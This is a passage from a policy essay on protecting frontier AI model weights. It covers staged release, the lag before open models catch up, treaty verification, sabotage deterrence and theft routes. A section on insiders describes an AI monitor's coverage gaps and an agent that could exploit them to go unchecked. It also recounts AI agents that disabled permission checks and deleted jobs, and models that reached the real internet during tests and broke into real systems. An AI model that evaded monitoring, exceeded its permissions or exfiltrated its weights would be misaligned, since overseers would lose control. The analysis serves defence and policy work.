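Giving fewer organisations access would reduce this risk but leave out more defenders. Tech Brew reported that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect power grids and other vital systems, had no access to Mythos Preview when the news broke. Anthropic later extended Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. This let many more defenders begin repairs, but it also greatly increased the number of people who could share or lose a login.

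### How soon open models catch up

Even perfect security would not keep a new ability rare for long, because other developers keep improving their models and some publish the weights. As long as they do, a staged release can only delay wide access.

Estimates of that delay range from about three to ten months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* tracks general ability and hacking. AISI and CAISI have each compared GLM-5.2's hacking skills with those of earlier closed models. *How far behind are open models?* combines 17 benchmarks and separates benchmarks with public questions from those with private ones.

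| Source | Ability and models compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General, October 2025 | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| *How far behind are open models?* | General, public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | General, private benchmarks | 8–10 months |
| AISI | Hacking, open models from January to September 2025 | 6–10 months |
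| AISI | Hacking, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |
| CAISI | Hacking, GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| Epoch AI | Hacking, GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6–7 months |

The larger figure for private benchmarks is probably closer to the truth, because developers can't train on those questions. The gap also depends on the length of the task. On AISI's short hacking exercises, GLM-5.2 was four months behind. AISI also tested models on a simulated company network with about 20 machines, which it estimates a human expert would need 20 hours to break into fully. GLM-5.2 got only as far on this test as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. The longer test is more like a real attack, although the network has no active defenders. AISI puts less weight on this result because it has only a few such simulations.

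An average gap can mislead when progress comes in jumps. AISI counts Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 among the largest jumps in hacking ability it has seen, and warns that its estimate does not predict how soon open models will match them. If the usual gap of four to seven months applied, counting from 7 April, an open model would have matched Mythos Preview between early August and early November. In October, Epoch AI estimated that GLM-5.3 was level with the best closed models from around the spring, which fits that range fairly well.

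The Chinese company Z.ai also released its GLM-5.3 model in stages. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, vetted security partners evaluated the model for two weeks before Z.ai published the weights. Two weeks is enough time to find a serious problem and cancel the release, but not to fix much of the world's software. Z.ai also can't take back the weights once they are published, whereas Anthropic can still tighten Fable's filters or withdraw it.

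Defenders can prepare until an open model catches up or the weights leak, whichever comes first. If an open model is expected to catch up in six months but the weights leak publicly after one, defenders lose five months of preparation. A developer that releases in stages has to protect each model only until open models catch up, which is easier than protecting it indefinitely, but it must do so again for every large advance.

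### What defenders did with the time

Mythos Preview's early users found software flaws very quickly. The May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious ones. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 423 security bugs in April, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes the increase both to more capable models and to much better techniques for directing them and filtering their results.

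Repairs went more slowly in the more than 1,000 open-source projects that Anthropic also scanned. Anyone can read and reuse the code of such projects, which often depend on volunteers. By late May, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to their maintainers, who had fixed 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they couldn't keep up.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Schneier finds it suspicious that so few flaws have been repaired and objects to Anthropic withholding the details. He also denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. If he is right, keeping it from the public did little to help defenders, because attackers could already find flaws just as well with other models. AISI's tests are evidence against him, since Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated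 attacks from start to finish. His complaint about the repairs is harder to dismiss. Anthropic replies in part that many reports were still within the 90 days that software makers usually get before a flaw is made public, but it concedes that its findings were adding to an overloaded system.

The 90-day disclosure custom also fits poorly into the time available. If open models catch up in four months, a flaw reported on the first day becomes public with a month to spare, but a flaw found in the third month may still be unpatched when attackers have a model that can find it too.

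Users are still at risk after a repair is published, because attackers can compare the old and new code to find the flaw. This used to take expertise that few people had. When Anthropic tested Mythos Preview on 18 recent Firefox repairs, the model turned eight of them into working attacks by itself. In late October, less than seven months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Epoch AI showed that a model anyone could download, GLM-5.3, could do similar work. Firefox's developers publish repairs to the code before users receive the update, and GLM-5.3 used such repairs to build working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. Software makers can respond by delivering repairs sooner after publishing them, and users can respond by installing updates sooner.

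A head start of months helps more against some dangers than others. Anthropic estimates that a serious software flaw found by Mythos Preview takes two weeks to repair on average, once someone starts working on it. If a model made it easier to create a dangerous virus, defenders might need new vaccines and stockpiles of protective equipment, which usually take longer to produce than open models take to catch up.

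### After a leak

A developer that discovers its model has leaked publicly can still help defenders. It can tell software makers which flaws the model finds easily and ask them to fix those first. It can also immediately offer its hosted version to many more defenders, because withholding the model from them no longer keeps it from attackers. If it has a stronger model that has not leaked, it can give them access to that too.

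Removing copies from popular websites is worthwhile even though others will survive, because it delays people who lack the skill or patience to find another copy. Cloud companies can also refuse to run the model for customers, though this would hardly affect a well-funded attacker with its own chips. The cost of computing won't stop smaller groups. AISI calculates that, at advertised prices, a long simulated attack costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

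Organisations can also protect themselves against undiscovered flaws. Anthropic recommends mostly long-standing measures: requiring a second proof of identity at login, switching off unneeded features, and keeping detailed logs so that staff notice an intruder. These limit what an attacker can do with any one flaw, whichever model found it.

Defenders can use freely available models too. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, thinks this is overstated because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week, faster than a hospital can.

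## Pauses, treaties and deterrence

A pause is meant to stop anyone from building a more capable model, whereas a staged release controls who can use an existing one. An enforceable pause has to prevent large new training runs, including secret ones, and limit both further training of existing models and research into methods that would get the same result with less computing power. If some existing models are already dangerous, it also has to control who runs them.

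### What a cheat can skip

Someone who already holds the weights of a frontier model can skip most of the forbidden training. This shortens breakout time, the time a cheat needs to reach a forbidden capability. If *p* is the time spent on preparation, *C* the number of arithmetic operations that the training still requires and *R* the number that the cheat's chips do each second, then

breakout time = *p* + *C*/*R*.

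Suppose, for illustration, that training a model with the forbidden capability takes 10^27 operations. A cheat has 10,000 hidden chips that together perform 4 × 10^18 operations a second, about what Nvidia H100s manage at 40 per cent of their rated speed. Leaving preparation aside, training from scratch would take about eight years. If the cheat has stolen a frontier model and needs only 10^25 operations of further training, that would take about 29 days.

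| What the cheat starts with | Training still needed | Time with 10,000 chips | Chips needed to finish in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No useful weights | 10^27 operations | About 8 years | About 79,000 |
| A stolen frontier model | 10^25 operations | About 29 days | About 800 |
| A stolen model that already has the forbidden capability | None | Time to copy and start it | Only enough to run it |

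Eight years gives other countries time to find the project, impose sanctions and see whether they work, but after 29 days they might still disagree about the evidence.

Theft also makes cheating easier to hide, because a cheat who is willing to wait can use what was stolen to get by with far fewer chips. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, expect that governments could find a data centre with 10,000 chips fairly easily, but are unsure about one with 1,000.

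The example assumes that the stolen model leaves only a hundredth of the training to do. A model much further from the forbidden capability would save the cheat less training, and nobody can measure that distance in advance. Better training methods also shorten breakout time. Aschenbrenner estimated a threefold improvement each year, a figure that Scher and colleagues also cite. After three years at that rate, the eight-year run would take about three and a half months, so a pause that limited only chips would grow weaker every year.

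### A draft treaty

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would cause human extinction. They have drafted a treaty to halt progress towards it, possibly for decades, under a coalition led by the US and China. Its main limits are these:

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| New training runs | Banned above 10^24 operations |
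| Further training of models that predate the treaty | Banned above 10^23 operations |
| Any training run above 10^22 operations | American and Chinese inspectors on site must both approve it |
| Groups of chips more powerful than 16 H100s | Allowed only in declared, monitored data centres |

By mid-2025 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit on new training. DeepSeek V3, for example, took about 3 × 10^24 operations. Developers have published the weights of many of these models, and nobody can take those files back, so the treaty would let people keep using the models and restrict only further training.

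According to the paper, 16 H100s would need about a week to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24. A small hidden cluster would therefore be of little use for building a new model. It would be more useful for improving an existing one, because by the same arithmetic it would reach the limit on further training in about ten weeks. The treaty also limits the memory of unmonitored clusters to 1,280 gigabytes, which rules out ordinary further training of the largest models.

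Inspectors would watch the monitored sites with cameras and measure their power use and network traffic. Operators would declare what their chips were doing, and inspectors could rerun some of the work to check. Inspectors could also slow the connections between groups of chips. This would hinder training a model more than running one, because chips exchange far more data when training together.

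The treaty also restricts research into better general training methods, training spread across many small sites, and more efficient AI chips. To enforce this, governments would interview researchers, track where they work and offer asylum to whistleblowers. The authors estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Even so, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) called verification of the research ban one of the plan's weak points.

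A government that suspects a secret project in another country could request an inspection, and inspectors would have to get access within 24 hours of approval. Approval would require consensus on a council whose first members are the US and China, so either could block an inspection of its own sites, but not the treaty's other remedies. These begin with diplomacy and sanctions and extend to cyberattacks, seizure of chips and, as a last resort, military strikes. The other parties would agree not to treat a proportionate strike as aggression. A country that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large clusters.

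Scher and colleagues also considered destroying the world's AI chips and the factories that make them, which might lengthen breakout time to a decade or more. They decided against it because people could then no longer run today's useful models. Their treaty therefore sacrifices less, but it leaves the chips in place for anyone who obtains a forbidden model.

### Knowing where every copy runs

The draft works best while no existing model is dangerous to run. Its authors judged in August 2025 that models of the time did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence much. In his talk that month, Scher said that the treaty would have to set its limits differently once dangerous models existed. Mythos Preview suggests that such models already exist, at least for hacking.

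Controlling how people run a model is harder than controlling training because running one takes so little hardware. In imec's test, GLM-5.2 ran on eight B200 chips, which have only slightly more computing power than the 16 H100s that the treaty would leave unmonitored.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) set out two conditions for monitoring the use of a model. Inspectors have to know about every running copy, and the agreed oversight has to apply to each of them. They concluded that the most promising way to meet the first condition was to keep the weights in a few known data centres, secured well enough to stop any copy from leaving. They warned that this approach might be the only chance to monitor how a model is run, and estimated that it would take one to five years to develop.

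Companies normally need security to protect their models from thieves, but security under a treaty must also guard against the owner breaking the agreement. A government could order its own engineers to copy the model weights to a secret site, and a rival is unlikely to trust guards who answer to that government. The rival therefore needs to check the security for itself.

Confinement needs to start early, because an owner can't prove that nobody copied a model before the inspectors arrived. It can give a rival confidence that models trained under observation haven't been copied, but much less confidence about older ones.

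### Security that a rival can check

An inspector judging whether weights could leave a building would want to know how the network is laid out, which software it runs and which employees have access. A spy planning to steal the weights would want the same information. The owner may therefore help a rival plan a theft by disclosing its defences, but it gives the rival reason to suspect cheating if it hides them.

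Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors who see sensitive code could live on site, with limited communication home, until what they know is out of date. They think this could take from a few months to a couple of years. Knowledge of a building's defences would probably stay useful for longer, since buildings and guard routines change more slowly than AI methods.

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a way for a rival to check a data centre's traffic while learning very little about it. Devices on every cable to the outside world compute a hash of whatever passes through. A hash is a short fingerprint that is always the same for the same data, but nobody can feasibly reconstruct the data from it. The rival receives only the hashes. It later picks some of them, and the owner sends the underlying data to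 a separate secure facility. The facility checks that the data match the hashes and that the declared work produced the data, without showing the data to the rival.

Neither side has to trust a processor controlled by the other. An optical splitter gives the owner a copy of everything sent to the rival, to confirm that it contains only hashes. The device also evens out the timing of outgoing data packets and replaces arbitrary numbers in their headers, because an insider could hide a message in either.

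The rival can check a small random sample of the records. If a fraction *f* of the records is false, *k* checks find at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*. For example, 3,200 checks have a 96 per cent chance of finding one if one record in 1,000 is false. A fully used link of 100 gigabits a second carries about a petabyte a day. A thousandth of that is a terabyte, enough for the weights of a large model. A thief could spread the terabyte over ten days to make it less conspicuous, but if the rival makes 3,200 checks every day, its chance of catching the theft over the ten days is still about 96 per cent.

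This method doesn't stop someone from carrying out a hard drive or using a hidden transmitter, so it works only if someone also watches the site. Under a 1987 missile treaty, American and Soviet inspectors searched vehicles leaving each other's missile plants without entering the plants. Inspectors could do something similar at data centres, though a hard drive is much easier to hide than a missile.

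Both countries also have to trust the facility that checks the data. The method in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), which checks a model's output for signs of theft, similarly depends on a server running the checking code correctly. One suggested safeguard is for independent teams to run several servers isolated from one another.

Researchers have proposed other ways to keep track of a model or the chips that run it:

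| Proposal | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted weights | Only approved chips can decrypt the model | A state that owns the chips may be able to extract the keys |
| Split model | A small, essential part of the model runs only at a monitored site | A cheat might reproduce the missing part |
| Restrictions built into AI chips | Chips refuse to run unapproved models, or report what they run | Nearly all the world's AI chips would need them |
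| Mutually trusted data centre | Both sides rerun samples of declared work there | Neither side may trust the chips inside it |
| AI inspector | An AI system examines the site and reports only whether it complies | Both sides have to trust the AI, and someone may trick it |

Restrictions built into chips could reveal the least to a rival, because nobody would need to enter the building. But *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) acknowledges that such chips give no information about data centres that don't use them, where a race could continue in secret. In the near term, confining the weights, searching people leaving the site and hashing the traffic is probably the most practical combination, since it requires no new AI chips. Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. Making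 it reliable against a state that wants to cheat would presumably take much longer.

### Deterrence by sabotage

States that can't agree on inspections may still restrain each other with threats. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Each state expects its rivals to disable any AI project that seems about to dominate them or escape its owner's control, so none attempts one. According to the paper, this is already the default situation between the great powers and doesn't require a long treaty negotiation.

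"Superintelligence Strategy" describes an escalation ladder of attacks a state could use to stop a rival's AI project. The state begins with espionage, then moves to covert sabotage, such as corrupting a training run so that the model works badly. The next steps are open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, then missile strikes, and finally attacks on targets unrelated to AI. The paper recommends that each side know the other's ladder in advance, so that neither mistakes a limited attack for the start of a war.

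The paper also recommends that companies protect weights from terrorists and from employees who might leak them, which is roughly RAND's SL3. It argues that a public release of weights that could help someone make a biological weapon is potentially far worse than theft by a superpower. But it advises against trying to keep out the most capable states, arguing that this would take years, drive away foreign researchers, including the many Chinese nationals at American companies, and still fail. It also warns that the attempt would alarm rivals and make escalation more likely.

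Very strong security would probably weaken this kind of deterrence, though not end it. Suppose that a rival would lose 100 units if the other state became dominant, 1 unit by carrying out covert sabotage, and 50 by launching a missile strike, which risks war. If either attack is certain to work, sabotage makes sense once the chance of dominance passes 1 per cent, but a strike only above 50 per cent. A state that shuts out saboteurs can therefore go much further before its rival has good reason to attack, but the attack would then be an act of war. Strong security also makes it harder for the rival to estimate the chance of dominance. The ineffective American cyberattacks on DeepCent in *AI 2027* are a milder example of security weakening deterrence.

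A large data centre is still hard to hide or defend, however good its computer security. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that building one underground would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and would cost several hundred billion dollars in total. They suggest that states agree not to build data centres underground, as the US and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit their missile defences.

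Weak security also undermines deterrence, because stolen copies of a model can survive an attack on its data centre. Hendrycks and colleagues include the theft of weights among the covert attacks in their escalation ladder, but theft leaves the original project running and creates a second one that must also be deterred.

In principle, a state could make its weights hard to copy and still leave its data centre easy to disable, since strict limits on outgoing data don't stop a rival from cutting the power. Hendrycks and colleagues mention joint off-switches, and Scher and colleagues discuss switches that would let the US and China shut down each other's clusters. Inspections could give the rival the information it would otherwise get by spying. It is harder to protect the weights while leaving covert sabotage possible, because an intruder who can alter the weights during training can often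 copy them as well. Once states have to negotiate switches and inspections, deterrence loses much of its advantage over a treaty.

The two approaches overlap. Hendrycks and colleagues call a treaty without verification "toothless" and expect states to break any treaty not backed by the threat of force. The draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute includes both verification and the threat of force, and its last resort is the kind of attack they describe. A treaty would add agreed limits, so that states know what will provoke an attack, and would oblige the attacker to explain what would end it.

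### Whether China would cheat

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that China would sign an agreement intending to break it. They write that American courts would make American companies comply, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure its own side did not. China is also behind in models and chips, so it would gain from any rule that slowed the leader. J. D. Vance, the US vice president, voiced a similar worry in an interview quoted by Cankaya and colleagues, saying he didn't know whether the US should pause, because China might carry on.

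Dodge and Hochberg add that inspectors could not verify compliance, because the same model can draft a legal brief or a fraudulent email and an inspector counting equipment could not tell which it was doing. They disclose that Claude largely wrote this part of their article. They also point to Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union's poor record on arms control.

Because Scher and colleagues do not assume that China or the US would be honest, their draft places American inspectors in Chinese data centres and Chinese inspectors in American ones, and each country continues its own intelligence work. The example of the legal brief is a good objection to rules about what people do with a model. It is a weaker objection to a limit on training, because training takes many more chips than ordinary use and leaves different traces. But if China already had a model that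 was dangerous to run, inspectors would have to monitor its use, and the objection would be much stronger. How far an agreement can survive cheating therefore depends partly on whether the weights of such models stay confined.

Scher also replies that a country that cheats and builds a superintelligence it can't control destroys itself along with everyone else, whereas nuclear weapons give their owner an advantage. This argument would deter only leaders who believed it. Hendrycks and colleagues expect that officials might accept a more than 10 per cent risk of losing control if the alternative was to fall behind a rival. Scher and colleagues concede that in mid-2025 neither government was worried enough to agree to a halt.

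The historical cases are mixed evidence. Dodge and Hochberg themselves write that other countries knew Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles but lacked the will to respond. A firm commitment to act might have helped, though better inspections would not have. The draft treaty is meant to provide such a commitment, but governments might not keep it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons programme despite sanctions.

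Dodge and Hochberg recommend that the US develop AI as fast as possible and deny China advanced chips and the tools to make them, rather than seek a treaty. This avoids relying on Chinese promises but depends on export controls that Dodge and Hochberg describe as badly enforced. It also requires American companies to keep their model weights from Chinese spies when China would have even more reason to steal them.

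## How model weights can be stolen and how well companies guard them

A state that wants a rival's model can bribe an engineer, tamper with a supplier's equipment or look for a poorly protected copy instead of attacking the rival's servers directly. RAND lists 38 ways a thief could get closer to a model's weights, in nine groups.

### Thirty-eight routes

| Group | Routes | What the thief does, in general terms |
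|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorized code | 4 | Exploits software flaws, either known ones that nobody has repaired or ones the maker hasn't found |
| Stolen credentials | 4 | Tricks someone into giving up a login, or guesses or finds one, then widens the access it gives |
| Attacks on access control | 4 | Defeats the encryption or login system itself, sometimes through a weakness planted on purpose |
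| Going round the main defences | 3 | Finds a wrongly configured system, a forgotten copy or a weaker way to log in |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Exploits flaws in machine-learning software, or reconstructs a model from its answers |
| Hard-to-reach data and networks | 3 | Taps communications, reads signals that leak from equipment, or reaches machines kept off the internet |
| Physical access | 7 | Gets at buildings or devices, by anything from a planted gadget to a military takeover |
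| Suppliers | 3 | Compromises the equipment, code or contractors that the company relies on |
| People | 5 | Bribes or blackmails staff, or gets an agent hired |

RAND's team included an attack route if it found a real case of someone using it, whether or not the target was an AI company. It also included a few routes without public evidence, because most of the experts who commented thought them likely or several knew of secret cases. Some of the tools are cheap, such as a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device.

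The team asked its 32 experts to rate how feasible each route was for each of the five classes of attacker, on a scale from 1 (low) to 5 (high). Each score represents the chance that a single operation would succeed against an ordinary technology company with SL1 protection. An operation succeeds if it gets the attacker closer to the weights, since most thefts would combine several routes. The experts revised the scores over several rounds and at workshops, but most commented on only a minority of the routes. The team settled each score by judgement instead of taking an average, and overruled any expert who called a route infeasible when attackers of that class had already used it. The scores are best read as a rough ranking. Fourteen of the experts worked at frontier AI companies, and only two specialised in insider threats.

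The experts mostly agreed about ordinary hacking, and they agreed that insiders are a major danger that deserves much more effort. They differed widely over physical break-ins, suppliers, spying and eavesdropping, which academics study less and fewer attackers attempt. They differed most over side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from things like a machine's stray signals, and over whether some attackers have a ready supply of undiscovered software flaws. They also disagreed more about leading states than about criminals. Nearly everyone agreed that nobody knew how well the AI-specific routes would work.

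Eight of the 38 routes were probably feasible only for the two strongest classes of attacker, so a company that wants to stop criminals can ignore them. RAND used the scores in this way to decide which defences belong at each security level.

The scores describe what was feasible in 2024, and some are probably too low now that models such as Mythos Preview can find undiscovered flaws. Criminals with a model like that could do some of the hacking that once required a state, though they would still lack a state's spies and wiretaps.

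### Why one strong defence is not enough

Unbreakable encryption doesn't stop an engineer who holds the key from copying the file, and careful hiring doesn't protect against network equipment that arrives already compromised. Suppose each of the nine groups gives an attacker an independent 10 per cent chance of success. The attacker's chance of succeeding with at least one is 1 − 0.9^9, or 61 per cent. If the company blocks one group completely and leaves the others alone, that overall chance falls only to 57 per cent. If the company instead halves the chance in every group, the overall chance falls to 37 per cent.

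Layers of defence help more, because a thief who needs several steps can be stopped at any of them. If getting into the network, reaching the weights and getting the file out each have a 30 per cent chance of success, an outsider manages all three less than 3 per cent of the time. An employee who already works with the weights needs only the last step, so their chance is 30 per cent.

### Insiders

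The experts RAND interviewed worried about more than the bribery and blackmail of insiders, because an insider can also plant a device, weaken a security setting or tell an outside team where to look. Insiders can therefore make many of the other ways of stealing weights easier.

The risk of theft depends heavily on how many people have access to the weights. Suppose each of them has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of stealing the weights or helping someone who does. With 50 people, the chance that at least one does so within a year is about 5 per cent. With 1,000 people, the number Dean assumes for a leading company in late 2024, it is 63 per cent.

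AI companies have begun hiring people with intelligence experience. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, reports that OpenAI has recruited from the CIA. The chief executive of Strider, a firm that tracks state espionage, said that foreign governments target large technology companies the way they target countries.

Some insiders are now AI agents that write code, run commands and start other agents on the company's own machines. A model that pursued its own goals might therefore copy its weights out without human help. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report describes how the company watches for such behaviour. For more than 90 per cent of employees, an AI monitor checked at least a tenth of the code edits and commands that came from Claude Code. It raised about 10,000 alerts a week. Other models filtered and summarised these, and a researcher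 reviewed about 20 of the full records. In a test on 187 invented attacks, the monitor caught 91 per cent.

Anthropic published its next risk report, a 186-page document, in August. A security blogger's reading of it, ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), points out that the monitoring is uneven. The monitor checks everything from some common agent tools but only 0.2 per cent of certain other internal traffic. If those checks are random, an agent could take 100 harmful actions there with an 82 per cent chance that none would be checked. A researcher from the evaluation group METR spent three weeks attacking the system and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed.

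In one incident in the report, an employee whose AI use was neither monitored nor logged gave an agent an open-ended task on a group of machines with very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions, the agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of those deleted a large number of other jobs. Staff noticed only because the jobs disappeared, and an agent that had quietly copied a file would not have left such an obvious sign. Anthropic thinks the agent was trying to delete its own jobs and made a mistake, but has no record to confirm this. It has since added controls that would very likely have blocked the agents.

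Anthropic argues that it would probably catch a model trying to copy itself out of the company's systems. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi is not convinced that the company could reliably stop future models from doing this, and objects that Anthropic gives little reason to expect a successful escape to end well. Most current evidence concerns models that clumsily caused trouble while working on something else, which are easier to catch than a model trying to hide.

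### What thieves have taken so far

The *International AI Safety Report* found no publicly confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights as of December 2025, and the December 2026 press reports about weak security at OpenAI and Anthropic describe no theft either. The LLaMA and Mistral leaks began with people who had received the files legitimately.

People have stolen confidential information other than model weights from AI companies. In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of its technology from staff discussions. OpenAI told its employees that April, but the public learned of the break-in only when a newspaper reported it in July 2024. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing confidential files about AI chips and data centres.

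According to Anthropic's August report, contractors at data-labelling firms used Mythos Preview without authorization in April after exploiting a flaw in a data-collection platform and obtaining a key that let them send requests to the model. Press accounts had attributed the access to a guessed web address. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it, according to ai.rud.is.

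In September, someone used Claude to break into ChatGPT as part of a bug-hunting programme, which aimed to find weaknesses before a criminal did (Rao, 2026, *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT*). The break-in still shows that a model anyone can pay for can help someone get past a leading company's defences.

None of these cases involved the weights, which companies guard more closely than their chat systems or their contractors' platforms. A company might therefore keep its weights safe despite bad security in many other places. But a thief can use a contractor's login or a staff discussion to plan the next step, and RAND lists both as routes towards the weights.

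### Why silence is weak evidence

According to RAND, most state hacking groups stay inside a network for years before anyone finds them. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. RAND concludes that counting only detected attacks leads people to underestimate the advanced ones.

An absence of reported thefts is more reassuring if a theft would be likely to become public. Suppose that, before checking for such reports, someone thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a state has already stolen a frontier model. Finding no reports would lower that estimate to 28 per cent if the public would hear of only one such theft in ten, but to 8 per cent if it would hear of eight in ten.

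AI companies have been slow to notice some of their own failures. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's bioweapon filters were off for all traffic from the outside workers who rate its models' answers. About 50,000 people had this access, and they had some 133 million exchanges with the models. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have caught, which is partly why the gap lasted 11 months. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that outside vendors had vetted these workers and that many vendors' screening was poor. Anthropic later searched the surviving transcripts and found no worrying misuse.

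Another failure occurred during tests of hacking ability, when a mistake in an outside company's test environment let Claude models reach the real internet. In three cases they broke into real computer systems, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). thezvi counts 141,006 test runs with this unintended access, and points out that Anthropic found the problem only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records. These episodes make it harder to assume that a company would promptly notice a skilled thief, though a different team may well watch the weights more closely.

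The lack of public evidence of theft is more informative about some kinds of theft than others. If someone had posted the weights of Claude or GPT online, people would have recognised them within days, so this almost certainly hasn't happened. If a Chinese company were selling a stolen model under its own name, its products would probably not trail American ones by six to eight months. But an intelligence agency could use a stolen model for its own hacking without the weights appearing online or Chinese products catching up.

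### The December 2026 reviews

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to state hackers, including China's (main findings relayed in Faisal 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Two people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that both companies were at or just below SL3, a security level meant to stop criminal gangs but not a government's hackers.

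Brianna Rosen, a former official on the US National Security Council who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, thought that the companies' spending on security did not match what they say about the risks, and that the government should require them to do more. She was one of the experts RAND thanked for helping with its 2024 study. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) puts both companies below SL3, but most accounts say "at or just below".

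Anthropic disputed the newspaper's description of the reviews and said that RAND had carried them out without access to the company's internal systems. The lack of access makes the rating less certain, but it doesn't show that the rating is too low. An outside reviewer can't test whether a control works and may not know about secret defences, but can also miss weaknesses. The public knows of the rating only through two unnamed people, and Reuters could not confirm the report.

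### What Anthropic leaves out of scope

Anthropic's own documents support a rating near SL3. The company calls its main set of protections ASL-3, which is its own label and isn't the same as RAND's SL3. ASL-3 is meant to stop most criminal gangs, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies from stealing weights. Anthropic listed three kinds of attacker that it does not cover:

- state programmes that specifically target the company, for instance through new kinds of attack or by recruiting an insider
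- about ten other groups with the resources or backing of a state, which can develop new attacks from undiscovered flaws
- sophisticated insiders, which Anthropic defines as people who have lasting access to systems that process the weights, or who can ask for temporary access

RAND's SL3 includes protection against insiders, so a company that leaves out the insiders with the best access probably falls a little short of it. Readers could have inferred this from the February report. The August report again put sophisticated insiders and states with new attack methods out of scope, and added that no frontier developer, including Anthropic, can yet stop them. According to Faisal, Anthropic said it was investing heavily to be able to do so.

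An attacker who is out of scope still faces the ordinary defences, and both reports list ten. Employees' computers can run only approved software, and staff log in with physical security keys, which fake login pages can't copy. Only approved, company-managed devices can reach the systems that hold the weights, and a second employee must approve each request for access. People with high-level access to the company's cloud accounts must log in again every hour. Network barriers separate the more sensitive systems from the rest, and the company rejects commands from unapproved locations even with a valid login. It also blocks anyone from saving weights to storage outside its perimeter and uses automated systems to search activity logs for unusual activity.

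The tenth control limits how fast data can leave. A two-terabyte file takes under three minutes to copy over a 100-gigabit-per-second link but more than 18 days at 10 megabits per second, which gives the security team longer to notice. The limit slows a spy as much as a criminal, unless the spy can switch it off.

Outsiders can't easily tell how well these measures work. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic blacked out its caveats on six of the ten measures in the August report and did not reveal which six. It had a good reason, since a published list of weaknesses would help thieves, but readers therefore have to take the company's word for the strength of its defences. RAND's reviewers apparently had no inside access either.

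Anthropic expects guarding its model weights to get harder. It keeps adding data centres from different providers, some with better security than others. AI is also improving attackers' abilities faster than companies are improving their defences. And as Anthropic closes off other ways to exploit its models, for example by checking customers' identities and making distillation harder, stealing the weights becomes more attractive by comparison.

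Encryption may also weaken. Faisal reports that on 2 December the US National Security Agency warned of undisclosed discoveries by AI companies that pose a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems. ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026), an Israeli account, adds that American officials did not consider the threat immediate or widespread. Eight technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, urged organisations to move to newer encryption as soon as possible.

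The best model to steal may be one that outsiders can't buy. Anthropic disclosed in August that it had an internal-only model, Model 2, which is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. On a test of how well a model can stand in for the company's own researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8 per cent and Mythos 5 scored 50.3 per cent, according to thezvi. A rival that stole Model 2 would get more help with its research than any paying customer could get.

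### Google DeepMind and the rest

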